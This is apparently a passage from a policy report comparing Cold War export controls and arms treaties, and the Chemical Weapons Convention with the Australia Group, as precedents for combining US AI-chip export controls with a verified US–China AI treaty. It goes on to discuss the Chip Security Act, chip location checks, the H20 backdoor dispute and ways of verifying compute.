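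There is no sign that the scandal affected the treaty, but it was not a severe test, because Moscow already had the machines and little reason to protest. Washington's dispute was with Japan and Norway, and Reagan opposed the bills against the two companies because he held the allied governments responsible for weak controls. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for such exports from one year to five. In early 1988 CoCom agreed on shorter lists of controlled products and stricter policing, according to the Wall Street Journal's *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*.

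The ban on exceptions is better evidence that export controls and arms control can coexist. It hurt the Soviet Union directly, and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty even though Washington kept the ban in place until 1989.

### Whether the embargo slowed the Soviet Union

Soviet computing was far behind, but it is hard to tell how much of the lag came from the embargo and how much from central planning. *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese 2023) presents the embargo as one part of a successful American strategy. Soviet organisations bought and stole computer technology instead of developing their own, and Reagan exploited their weakness by demonstrating weapons that depended on computers. A Hoover Institution study draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Soviet case, concluding that broad export controls might not help the United States compete with China, particularly in advanced or military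 technology.

Officials at the time also disagreed about the value of the controls. The National Academy of Sciences found in a report that they were costly to the American economy and ineffective at stopping important technology from reaching the Soviet Union. Stephen Bryen, who helped run the controls at the Pentagon and had an obvious interest in defending them, dismissed it as "a sloppy report" in an interview with Multinational Monitor (1987).

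Some of the disagreement is about which goods the allies controlled. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* says that CoCom's early lists included typewriters, and that Western governments overlooked most evasions, even ones that helped Soviet missile designers. Later lists were more selective. In 1984 CoCom allowed the sale of more types of computers but embargoed the designs and technology for making them, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc* (1984). The United States made a similar distinction in 2026 when it licensed some finished chips for sale to China but restricted the machines that make them.

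*Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) found that changes in Western controls during the 1960s led to changes in Soviet technology policy. The embargo thus influenced what the Soviet Union tried to do for itself, whether or not it slowed Soviet progress overall.

French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom was a relic that went "against the spirit of detente". Daniels's account suggests that it did not only harm relations with Moscow, because the inspected computer sales helped to build some trust. The damage to relations among the allies is easier to document. West German and French officials complained of slow, unpredictable American decisions, and some suspected Washington of delaying their exports to help American companies. This damage may be the more useful warning for the United States if it wants Dutch and Japanese help with controls on China.

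### Why coexistence was possible, and whether AI is similar

By 1972 each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Neither expected a few hundred extra missiles to bring victory, which made it easier to accept limits. Parity was only approximate, and the side with the larger arsenal sometimes accepted the larger cut. Gorbachev told Shultz that Soviet critics were asking why their country had accepted INF reductions four times as large as the American ones. The United States is far ahead of China in AI hardware, though their best models are only months apart. In an AI agreement the United States would probably have to make the larger concession, but so far it has wanted to widen its lead.

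Fear of nuclear war gave the American and Soviet governments a reason to bargain with each other. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* traces the INF Treaty to changes in thinking about nuclear war in both countries from the mid-1970s. At their summit in December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement*. No AI accident has yet frightened leaders as Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis did. Xi and Trump's shared fear of AI is probably enough for them to agree to an incident channel, but not to inspectors in data centres.

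Having different officials handle export controls and arms control was helpful but not essential. In the 1980s a specialist ambassador, Maynard Glitman, led the American INF delegation, while mid-level diplomats and technicians ran CoCom in Paris, so the missile negotiators did not have to argue about milling machines. Yet in the 1970s leaders discussed computers and missiles at the same summits and still signed agreements on both. Bessent's Treasury has helped to write chip rules while he negotiates with China on AI, but this overlap should not be fatal to the talks.

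The embargo and the treaties could coexist mainly because the treaties counted weapons that the Soviet Union designed and built itself. Smuggled Western electronics may have improved some Soviet missiles, but SALT I counted launchers and the INF Treaty counted missiles, regardless of quality. The Toshiba machines improved submarines, which the INF Treaty did not cover. American officials could therefore tighten the embargo without changing either side's position under the treaties.

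With AI, inspectors would count the same chips that export controls restrict. Every chip that the United States licenses, refuses to license or fails to stop at the border affects how much compute China has under a limit. An honest Chinese declaration would also expose smugglers, which could put China's supply of chips at risk. Soviet officers who showed inspectors a missile base revealed military secrets, but they did not endanger their supply of missiles.

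The overlap could help in one way, because a single system for checking where exported chips are and how they are used might serve both an export licence and a treaty. The computer safeguards of the 1970s similarly supported trade and helped build trust. For this to work, China would need assurance that it would not lose its chips by making an honest declaration, and it would have to accept similar checks on chips it makes itself. American laboratories would have to accept such checks too.

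### Sharing safety technology with a rival

Rivals can also make each other's technology safer without limiting it. The usual precedent, which McGuire also cites, is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch.

The United States was more cautious with Pakistan. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), American policymakers feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness and so raise the overall risk. RAND also thinks that sharing succeeded with the Soviet Union partly because American and Soviet specialists already had a history of contact. The lack of such contact hindered cooperation with Pakistan and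 China, although other circumstances favoured it.

RAND applies both points to AI. It recommends that American and Chinese experts get to know each other now, since cooperation may be hard to start in a crisis, but it warns against sharing many technical safety methods. Training a model on human ratings of its answers can make it more careful, but can also teach it Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also help train a model to do so. Research into how models work internally has occasionally suggested more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to developers short of chips. RAND considers it safer to discuss risk management, incident reporting and the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous. It adds that the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required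 in some form.

The Pakistani case only partly supports RAND's caution. Pakistan reportedly kept its warheads apart from its missiles, so locks might have encouraged it to take the new risk of keeping them together. The Soviet Union already had thousands of weapons ready to fire, and locks could make those safer immediately. Similarly, Chinese companies already run AI agents on a large scale, so better containment methods would reduce an existing danger. But if the Chinese army is holding back from using AI in weapons because it does not trust the systems, the same methods could lead it to start.

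## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Australia Group

In chemistry, a treaty and a supplier group cover many of the same goods, whereas the Cold War embargo and the missile treaties mostly covered different ones. China has belonged to the treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, since it took effect in April 1997, and international inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants more than 500 times. China does not belong to the Australia Group, a mostly Western club that coordinates export controls on chemicals and equipment. It has objected to such controls for more than thirty years but has kept admitting the inspectors. This is the closest precedent for combining chip controls with an AI treaty, although the chemical controls have harmed China far less than the chip controls have.

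### How the Convention works

Members of the Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. They must also destroy the weapons they have. Compliance is hard to check because civilian industry needs many of the same ingredients. *Four Decades of the Australia Group*, published by the Indian defence think tank IDSA, reports that Iraq made mustard gas in the 1980s from thiodiglycol, which textile manufacturers used heavily. The Convention therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, with different levels of control.

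| Schedule | Examples | Peaceful use | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost none | At most one tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol | Some | Declarations and inspections above low thresholds |
| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Large-scale industry | Declarations above 30 tonnes a year, inspections above 200 |

Each member government declares its relevant plants every year, including some that make no listed chemical but could switch to making one. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then visit a sample of these plants. Members have agreed to pay for 241 industry inspections in 2027, according to a UK government statement.

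Inspections cover only a small share of sites each year. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) lists 1,390 Chinese sites open to inspection, about 28 per cent of the world total, which implies nearly 5,000 sites worldwide. At 241 inspections a year, inspectors would visit the average site about once every 20 years. China has been receiving 33 inspections a year, or one per site every 42 years, partly because the Convention caps inspections of lower-risk plants at 20 a year for any country. Inspectors go more often to the plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals.

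Challenge inspections exist to investigate suspicions about undeclared sites. *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, explains that any member may request one anywhere on another member's territory. The accused government has no right to refuse. No government has ever requested one, even when it had suspicions. The Washington Times (2025) reports that an American under-secretary of state told an OPCW conference of concerns about Chinese research on pharmaceutical-based agents, which could have military uses. Washington made the accusation publicly but did not request an inspection. A challenge that found nothing would embarrass the accuser, and China could respond by requesting an inspection of an American laboratory.

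China and the United States both ratified the Convention on 25 April 1997, and both were wary of inspectors from the start. China warned against any abuse of verification that endangered its sovereignty. The United States ratified on the condition that no sample collected on its territory would go to a foreign laboratory. Both statements appear in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, under *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*.

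### A supplier group with longer lists

The Australia Group is twelve years older than the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iraq had bought ingredients for its chemical weapons from Western companies and used the weapons against Iran. Australia responded by inviting countries that already had export controls to a meeting in Brussels in June 1985. The Australian chemist Robert Mathews drew up the first common list. According to *The Australia Group at 40*, published in Pearls and Irritations, the Group's early work contributed to Australia's efforts to bring about the Convention.

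The Group has no charter and works by consensus. Its 42 countries and the European Union agree on common control lists, but each government decides whether to grant an export licence, as the Australia Group (2026) restated after its June meeting in Paris. All 42 countries are also parties to the Convention.

The Australia Group's lists go well beyond the Convention's. According to NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*, members require licences for more than 60 ingredients of chemical weapons, as well as for manufacturing equipment, related technology and biological agents. Hydrogen fluoride, for example, which is used to make both sarin and refrigerants, is on the Group's list but in none of the Convention's schedules. Even if a plant in China passed every OPCW inspection, a German supplier would still need a licence to sell it hydrogen fluoride or a corrosion-resistant reactor, and the German government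 could refuse to grant one.

### The dispute over Article XI

Developing countries wanted a promise that the treaty would not keep them out of the chemical trade, and they got it in Article XI. *Article XI Economic and Technological Development*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires members to apply the Convention in a way that "avoids hampering the economic or technological development of States Parties". A later paragraph tells members not to maintain restrictions on one another's chemical trade that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken" in the treaty. Governments have argued ever since about which restrictions are incompatible.

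When China signed the Convention in 1993, it declared that all export controls inconsistent with it "should be abolished". Pakistan later said much the same. Iran went furthest, although the Australia Group was formed in response to chemical attacks on Iranians. Iran rejected any chemical export control that the Convention did not provide for and reserved the right to withdraw from the Convention if other members imposed incompatible restrictions.

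Critics argue that a member has already earned access to trade by giving up chemical weapons and opening its plants to inspection. If a few other members can still refuse it goods on their own suspicion, the critics say, they are judging its compliance without showing the OPCW any evidence. The critics can also cite a promise Australia made on the Group's behalf in August 1992, as negotiators were finishing the convention. Australia said that the Group's members would review their controls with the aim of removing them for states in full compliance, but the Group has since lengthened its control lists.

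The Australia Group replies that licensing helps its members carry out Article I, which forbids them to transfer chemical weapons or help anyone make them. A government that never checks where shipments are going cannot be sure it is keeping that promise. The Group's case is strong, because joining the Convention does not prove that a country complies with it. Syria joined in 2013, and in April 2021 the other members suspended some of its rights because it had possessed and used chemical weapons. Inspections cannot establish compliance either when the average plant is inspected once every few decades. But while the duty not to assist weapons programmes justifies checking shipments, it does not explain why a buyer refused by the Group's members should have nobody to appeal to.

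The dispute has since become routine. Members adopted decisions on Article XI in 2005, 2007, 2009 and 2011. China and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of developing countries, have been asking for a plan of action since 2007. They have mainly received training, such as the programmes the OPCW (2025) describes for improving laboratories, chemicals management and the exchange of knowledge. The Non-Aligned Movement and China again demanded the removal of "any discriminatory restrictions" in their *Statement on Behalf of the Members of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)* (2025).

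India's change of position suggests that some of the resentment came from being left out. IDSA (2008) describes the Group's early reputation as a Western club, similar to others that existed "to throttle economic development of third world countries". India joined the Group in 2018.

### China's record with the inspectors

China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to a white paper from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In March 2026, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation* (Shen, 2026) put the number of industrial inspections at more than 540, "with zero outstanding issue recorded." The OPCW keeps its inspection reports confidential, so outsiders cannot verify China's account of the results. The number of inspections is easier to trust because the OPCW would know if it were false.

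China also adopted much of the Group's policy without joining. It expanded its list of controlled chemicals in 1998, and in 2022 it revised its controls on equipment and on chemicals outside the treaty's schedules. NTI's *China Chemical Overview* reports that China has consulted regularly with the Group since 2006 and that its controls are in line with the Group's lists, though the size of the industry has made enforcement uneven. The norm spread despite China's exclusion because the Group publishes its lists and anyone can copy them.

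The dispute over Article XI does not appear to have made China less cooperative with inspectors. Shen urged "certain states" to stop restricting peaceful chemistry and cited the 540 inspections in the same speech. When China closed its borders to most foreigners during the pandemic, it made a special arrangement with the OPCW and received 15 inspections in 2022. China voted against the OPCW's budget five years in a row from 2018, but because it objected to funding investigations into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. It still paid its share, contributing more than €39 million from 2018 to 2022.

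However, China has its own reasons to want inspections. Japanese troops abandoned large numbers of chemical weapons in China in 1945, and the Convention obliges Japan to pay for destroying them. Of the 621 inspections China had received by April 2023, 146 concerned these weapons. Japan has missed four deadlines and may miss the next, in 2027. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) describes Chinese diplomats pressing Japan in front of representatives of more than 40 countries at the annual conference in The Hague this November. China would lose much of this leverage if it obstructed inspections itself. An AI treaty would need to offer China a benefit it valued as much.

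In the nuclear field, China belongs to both the treaty and the suppliers' group. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. In 1997 it joined the Zangger Committee, which lists nuclear goods that need safeguards. This was China's first multilateral export control regime, according to Anthony and Zanders in *Multilateral security-related export controls*. It entered the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. *China's Export Controls* (2021), from China's State Council Information Office, says that China now updates its nuclear lists in step with the Group's and exports nuclear materials only to countries that accept comprehensive safeguards. Membership gave China a say in the rules, though it did not end disputes over China's reactor sales to Pakistan. The nuclear suppliers admitted China as a seller whose exports worried them, but the United States could hardly offer it a similar seat among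 the countries that control chips, because their controls are aimed at China.

### Trade with countries outside the treaty

The Convention itself restricts trade with countries that have not joined. Members may not supply them with Schedule 1 chemicals. A ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with them took effect on 29 April 2000, three years after the treaty did. Members may export Schedule 3 chemicals to them only if the buyer's government certifies that the chemicals will be used for peaceful purposes and will not be re-exported.

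This gave countries with a chemical industry a reason to join. American manufacturers lobbied the Senate to ratify the Convention partly because they feared losing sales abroad. The dates in the Dutch treaty database suggest that other countries responded too. Six states, including Malaysia, Colombia and Kazakhstan, joined between mid-February and 20 April 2000, just before the Schedule 2 ban, and none joined in the three months after it. The numbers are small, and six more states joined later that year, so the deadline may only have hurried countries that were going to join anyway.

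Trade restrictions did little to persuade governments that wanted to keep chemical weapons, or the option of having them, to join the Convention. Libya joined in 2004 as part of a deal to give up its weapons programmes, and Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. Egypt and North Korea have never signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Even so, the Convention has 193 members.

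China supports this kind of pressure. In a joint statement, it and the Non-Aligned Movement insist that countries outside the Convention "should not derive any benefit". Beijing's complaint is therefore narrower than its language about abolishing controls suggests. It accepts restrictions that end when a country joins a treaty, but objects to restrictions that some treaty members keep on others. It objects to the American chip controls because there is no treaty China could join to end them. Several draft AI treaties copy the Convention's incentive to join.

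### Why chips are harder

The chemical case goes further than the Soviet one, since supplier controls and verified limits have covered the same industry for nearly thirty years. But the supplier controls have been mild. The Australia Group says its licensing has "a minimal impact on total trade". It has an interest in saying so, but China built the world's largest chemical industry while outside the Group. Licensing officials ask what a particular plant will do with a particular shipment, and most buyers get what they order.

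American officials have refused China the best AI chips, whoever the buyer is. People can use the same chip to design a drug, answer a shopper's questions or look for flaws in a power company's software, so a refusal affects the whole economy. The chemical equivalent would be an embargo on ethylene, the raw material for much of the plastics industry. China tolerated the Australia Group, but that is little evidence of whether it would have admitted inspectors under such an embargo.

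The Convention also required governments to give up weapons they were coming to value less. Troops with masks and suits can survive a gas attack, the wind can blow the gas back, and the major powers had nuclear weapons to deter one another. In 1990, before the Convention existed, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons. A cap on AI training would require the United States and China to limit a technology they increasingly want, because it is becoming more useful to armies every year.

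The convention's inspections are a better model. Chinese companies have let foreign inspectors into working factories full of trade secrets, which is more like opening a data centre than opening a missile silo. Data centre inspections would have to be much more frequent, because a training run lasts months and the average Chinese chemical plant goes decades without an inspection. But there are far fewer large data centres than chemical plants. The 33 visits a year that China already accepts would be enough for quarterly inspections of eight data centres.

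Chinese negotiators would probably ask for an equivalent of Article XI in any AI treaty. The November 2025 white paper extends their argument from chemistry to technology in general, opposing export controls "as a tool for decoupling", and its passage on military AI calls for an end to "deliberately created sci-tech barriers". The Convention's vague wording allowed both camps to sign, and they could argue about it for decades because so little trade depended on the answer. If an AI treaty were equally vague about whether the chip controls would continue, China could stop admitting inspectors the first time Washington refused an export licence. The negotiators would do better to specify which controls would end after which inspections.

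## Tracking AI chips: the Chip Security Act and the dispute over backdoors

Negotiators could not promise to lift a chip control after an inspection without a way to count and locate China's chips. American officials want the same information to catch smugglers, and Congress is close to requiring companies to collect it. This could help a treaty by giving its inspectors working tools that might otherwise never have been funded. But Chinese officials may refuse to allow those tools in their data centres if they come to see them as part of American enforcement. They showed such suspicion in July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in its H20 chip.

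### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The act is now part of the defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days as of 9 December, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, did not signal his support until 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico).

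Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains the Act's terms as of June, and negotiators may have changed some details since. It covers AI chips for data centres, and computers that contain them, when a company exports them or passes them on abroad. It leaves out gaming cards, ordinary processors and every chip inside the United States. Each covered chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that lets officials verify whether somebody has diverted it to China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Commerce Department could accept any of these:

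- periodic audits or stock counts at the buyer's site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps them under its control
- location checks, in which the chip answers a signal from a trusted server
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a forbidden country

The department could ask for different mechanisms in different places. For example, it might accept a signed statement from Microsoft for a data centre in Norway but demand location checks from a little-known operator in Malaysia. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), drafted in August, was stricter and would have required a mechanism for verifying location.

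The dates below assume that the president signs the bill on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department recommends mechanisms to Congress | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Department proposes a rule | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Department assesses stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
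| Department may require stronger mechanisms | 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the 2025 version gave the department 180 days to require the first mechanisms, about half the present limit. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects to "periodic" audits, because an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. The text also became weaker between March and June. The committee's version required the department to make companies report any chip whose mechanism failed to confirm that nobody had diverted it, while the June version only allows the department to.

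The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost federal agencies only $12 million through 2031, so companies would have to do most of the work of tracking millions of chips. Their trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Nvidia belongs to the association, but Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview in which Foster described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

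### How a location check works

A location check uses a chip's response time to work out how far it could be from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a reply that arrives after *t* milliseconds puts the chip within 100 × *t* kilometres of the server. A 10-millisecond reply, for example, puts it within 1,000 kilometres.

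Suppose an operator says that its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a server in nearby Singapore gets a reply from them in 3 milliseconds. The chips are then within 300 kilometres of Singapore. A reply from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, would take at least 20 milliseconds because it is about 2,000 kilometres away, so the 3-millisecond reply rules out Hainan without showing exactly where the chips are.

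Ruling out China is harder when a chip is near the border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from Chinese territory, so a server there would have to receive a chip's reply within 1.4 milliseconds to show that the chip is not in China. Ordinary delays in computers and network equipment could use up much of that time. Servers in several cities can narrow the area, because the chip has to be inside the circle around each one.

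A fast reply limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal in the fibre can travel faster than light. A slow reply proves almost nothing, since the network may be busy or the cable may take an indirect route. A chip that stops replying may be broken, switched off or smuggled, and someone has to check in person to find out which. Location checks therefore work best for choosing which sites to inspect.

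Even a fast reply shows only where the secret key is, so the check depends on the chip protecting that key. The check also does not show who is using the chip or for what. The Chinese companies that the November 2026 remote access rule targets rent chips in Malaysian data centres, and a location check would correctly locate those chips in Malaysia.

Location checks are more useful for enforcing export controls than for verifying a treaty. An American official mainly wants to know that a chip is not in China, while a treaty inspector would want to know that it is in a particular Chinese data centre. A 2-millisecond round trip between the chip and a server in Beijing would only show that the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server, an area that includes Tianjin. The inspector would still have to visit the data centre and count the chips.

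### The H20 backdoor dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain security risks in its H20 chip. It suspected the chip had a backdoor, a hidden way for someone other than the owner to access or control it. Nvidia had announced about two weeks earlier that Washington would let it resume H20 sales. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted advanced chips to carry tracking features and that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It ordered Nvidia to hand over documents but published no evidence of a backdoor.

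Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoor through which anyone could remotely access or control them. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that nobody should build one, because hackers would eventually find it. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. The government planned to hold spare keys to the device, but it dropped the project after researchers found flaws.

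In mid-August, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Putting a tracker in a shipment is very different from hiding a circuit in a chip, but the report probably did not reassure Beijing. Chinese officials questioned companies about their H20 orders and discouraged further purchases, and Nvidia asked suppliers to pause work on the chip. Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October, out of $57 billion in total revenue.

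It is hard to know how much of that collapse came from fear of backdoors. Beijing wanted customers for Huawei, and Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had offended many people in China by saying that Washington wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The security complaint may have been partly a pretext, but the episode is still a warning for treaty negotiators, because the regulator was able to cast doubt on the H20, which was already on sale, by citing a tracking bill that Congress had not passed and that did not mention the chip.

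The Act's supporters also describe its purpose in terms that Chinese officials could quote against any later proposal to use the same mechanism for a treaty. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill "is about winning the AI Arms Race".

A location check sends a signed reply when a server requests one, while a kill switch stops the chip from working. Huizenga's text states that it does not direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches, geofencing (which disables a chip outside a permitted area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks. But it does not forbid the department to require them under other laws. A Chinese customer who cannot read Nvidia's firmware also cannot be sure which functions it contains, or which ones the next update might add.

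American officials would react the same way to a Chinese device. The United States has shut Huawei's equipment out of its telephone networks for similar reasons, and it would not let Huawei supply the verification device for OpenAI's data centres. Neither country is likely to trust a device that the other designed alone, so the H20 dispute probably just raised earlier a problem that treaty negotiators would have faced anyway.

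### What verified limits would need

To check a limit on AI training, a government would need four things: an inventory of existing chips, reliable figures for new production, access to data centres, and some way to see what the chips are doing. Without any one of these, a violation could go undetected. Even with a perfect inventory, the government would need monitoring to detect a forbidden training run in a declared data centre, and perfect monitoring there would still not reveal a hidden data centre.

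*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) organises the problem around the rule that any computing power sufficient to break the agreement must be monitored. New chips have to go straight from the factory into monitored data centres, and investigators have to find existing chips and bring them in too. Inspectors then have to make sure that nobody uses the monitored chips for a forbidden purpose. If new chips never escape, investigators only need to search for hidden ones once, when the agreement begins.

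Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus on chips already under supervision. Seven include a register of chip locations, and seven include on-site inspectors. Only two propose ways to detect illegal chip trade, although smuggled chips would be one of the largest gaps in an inventory of China's chips.

One of the eight is a 2025 proposal by Mauricio Baker and colleagues for six layers of verification. The first is security features inside AI chips. Two more use devices that engineers attach from outside, one to record network traffic and the other to measure physical signals such as power use. The remaining three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering. Using several layers guards against the failure of any one of them. If each had a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation and they worked independently, the six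 together would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching it (1 − 0.6⁶). Real layers would not be fully independent, since a government that could intimidate whistleblowers could also coach staff before their interviews.

The table draws mainly on Koopmanschap and Barten and on Ansari, whose taxonomy rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Does it need China's consent? |
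|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and production records outside China | How many Western-designed chips exist and who bought them | In use | No |
| Satellite images and intelligence | Large data centres | In use | No |
| Location checks | That a registered chip is in the right region | Technically feasible, little used | Yes, for chips in China |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | How many chips a site holds | Familiar from other treaties | Yes |
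| Analysis of power and network data | Whether a cluster is training a model | Works when operators cooperate | Yes |
| Repeating parts of a declared training run | Whether the declaration was true | Research | Yes |
| Meters inside chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Research, no working prototype | Yes |

The methods that need no consent can find large sites and follow Western chips to their first buyer, but they cannot show what goes on inside a Chinese data centre. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training from cluster data with 95 per cent accuracy, across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who disguises the training, the case that matters most for a treaty.

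The table also shows which tools the Chip Security Act might undermine. China cannot stop Washington from studying satellite images or Nvidia's sales records, whatever it thinks of the Act. The Act puts at risk the methods that require a Chinese operator to run American technology inside its machines. The risk to human inspections is in between, because China already admits inspectors to chemical plants but might refuse ones who reported to the US Commerce Department.

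### A gap in the inventory

Suppose China declares its data centres but leaves out 100,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. In practice a large training run achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that, because chips spend time waiting for data. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the hidden chips could perform:

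100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

This is about 30 times the 10²⁵ operations above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The largest training runs have probably grown since. At the historical doubling time of about six months that Ansari cites, they would have reached roughly 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations by December 2026, more than ten times what the hidden chips could do.

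The hidden model would therefore not be the world's best. If developers also keep cutting the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a laboratory that knew the latest methods could use the hidden chips to match the best models of about a year earlier. A treaty that stopped everyone else from training larger models would shrink that lag, because a year later the same chips could achieve a result that would now take 9 × 10²⁶ operations.

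Inspectors would need a very accurate inventory to catch this gap, because the 100,000 chips amount to only about 5 per cent of China's stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips alone has a range thirteen times as wide as the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located only 15 per cent of them in specific buildings. Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites, and a government with spies and access to building permits would find more.

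Satellites would help if the hidden chips were all in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite surveillance reliably finds data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A site with 100,000 would draw ten times as much and need a lot of visible cooling equipment. A single site at the 10-megawatt limit would take 900 days to do the same computation as the larger site. That slowness makes it much less dangerous, although several small sites working together would weaken the protection it provides.

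Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail before the other parts of verification do. As developers learn to build a dangerous model with fewer chips, investigators have to find smaller buildings, which are far more numerous and look more like ordinary ones. But inspectors in a monitored data centre can watch every chip, however few a violation takes. The inventory at the start of an agreement is therefore especially important, and American export controls have been shaping it since 2022.

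### How export controls help and harm the count

Export controls make AI chips easier to track by keeping production concentrated and creating records of sales. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce high-bandwidth memory. A treaty body could learn most of what it needed about new chips by posting staff at a few sites in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Controls on chipmaking machines have helped to preserve this concentration, and export licences identify the buyers. When the Bureau of Industry and Security approved nearly 880,000 chips for companies with Chinese ties, each licence specified who could receive them.

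The Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to go further and keep a record of every exported chip, including its location and current user. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. It would probably be useful, but it would not cover chips in the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, although China would want a treaty to count those chips too. It would also leave out chips exported before the rule takes effect, unless somebody moves them again, so it would miss most of China's present stock.

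The controls do harm by giving people a reason to hide chips. If Chinese companies could buy H100s freely, nearly all of their Nvidia chips would appear in Nvidia's sales records. Instead, smuggled chips probably provide about a third of China's AI compute, and their owners have reason to fear any inventory. The Chip Security Act should reduce future smuggling, but it could also make the owners of chips already smuggled into China more determined to hide them.

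Chips made in China may become a bigger problem than smuggled ones. Epoch AI's and CNAS's estimates of Huawei's output in 2026 differ by about 490,000 H100-equivalents, nearly five times the gap in the example. Foreign inspectors could resolve the disagreement by monitoring SMIC's factories, but American controls have given China a reason to keep them out, since production details could help Washington choose its next restriction.

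The remote access rule may also make verification harder, because rented chips in third countries are among the easiest for a treaty to monitor. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the operator already records how many it uses and for how long, for billing. Ansari rates such records as usable today. If the rule pushes that company to buy Huawei chips for a data centre in China, Washington will have slowed the company down but will no longer be able to track its chip use this way.

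Ending the controls would not necessarily produce a better inventory. China would probably buy many more chips, so 100,000 would be a smaller share of the total and possibly easier to overlook. Beijing would also keep supporting Huawei. Washington could repair some of the damage while keeping the controls by offering an amnesty that makes any chip declared before a certain date legal, however it arrived. American prosecutors would have to drop some cases, and Congress would probably object that the amnesty rewarded smugglers.

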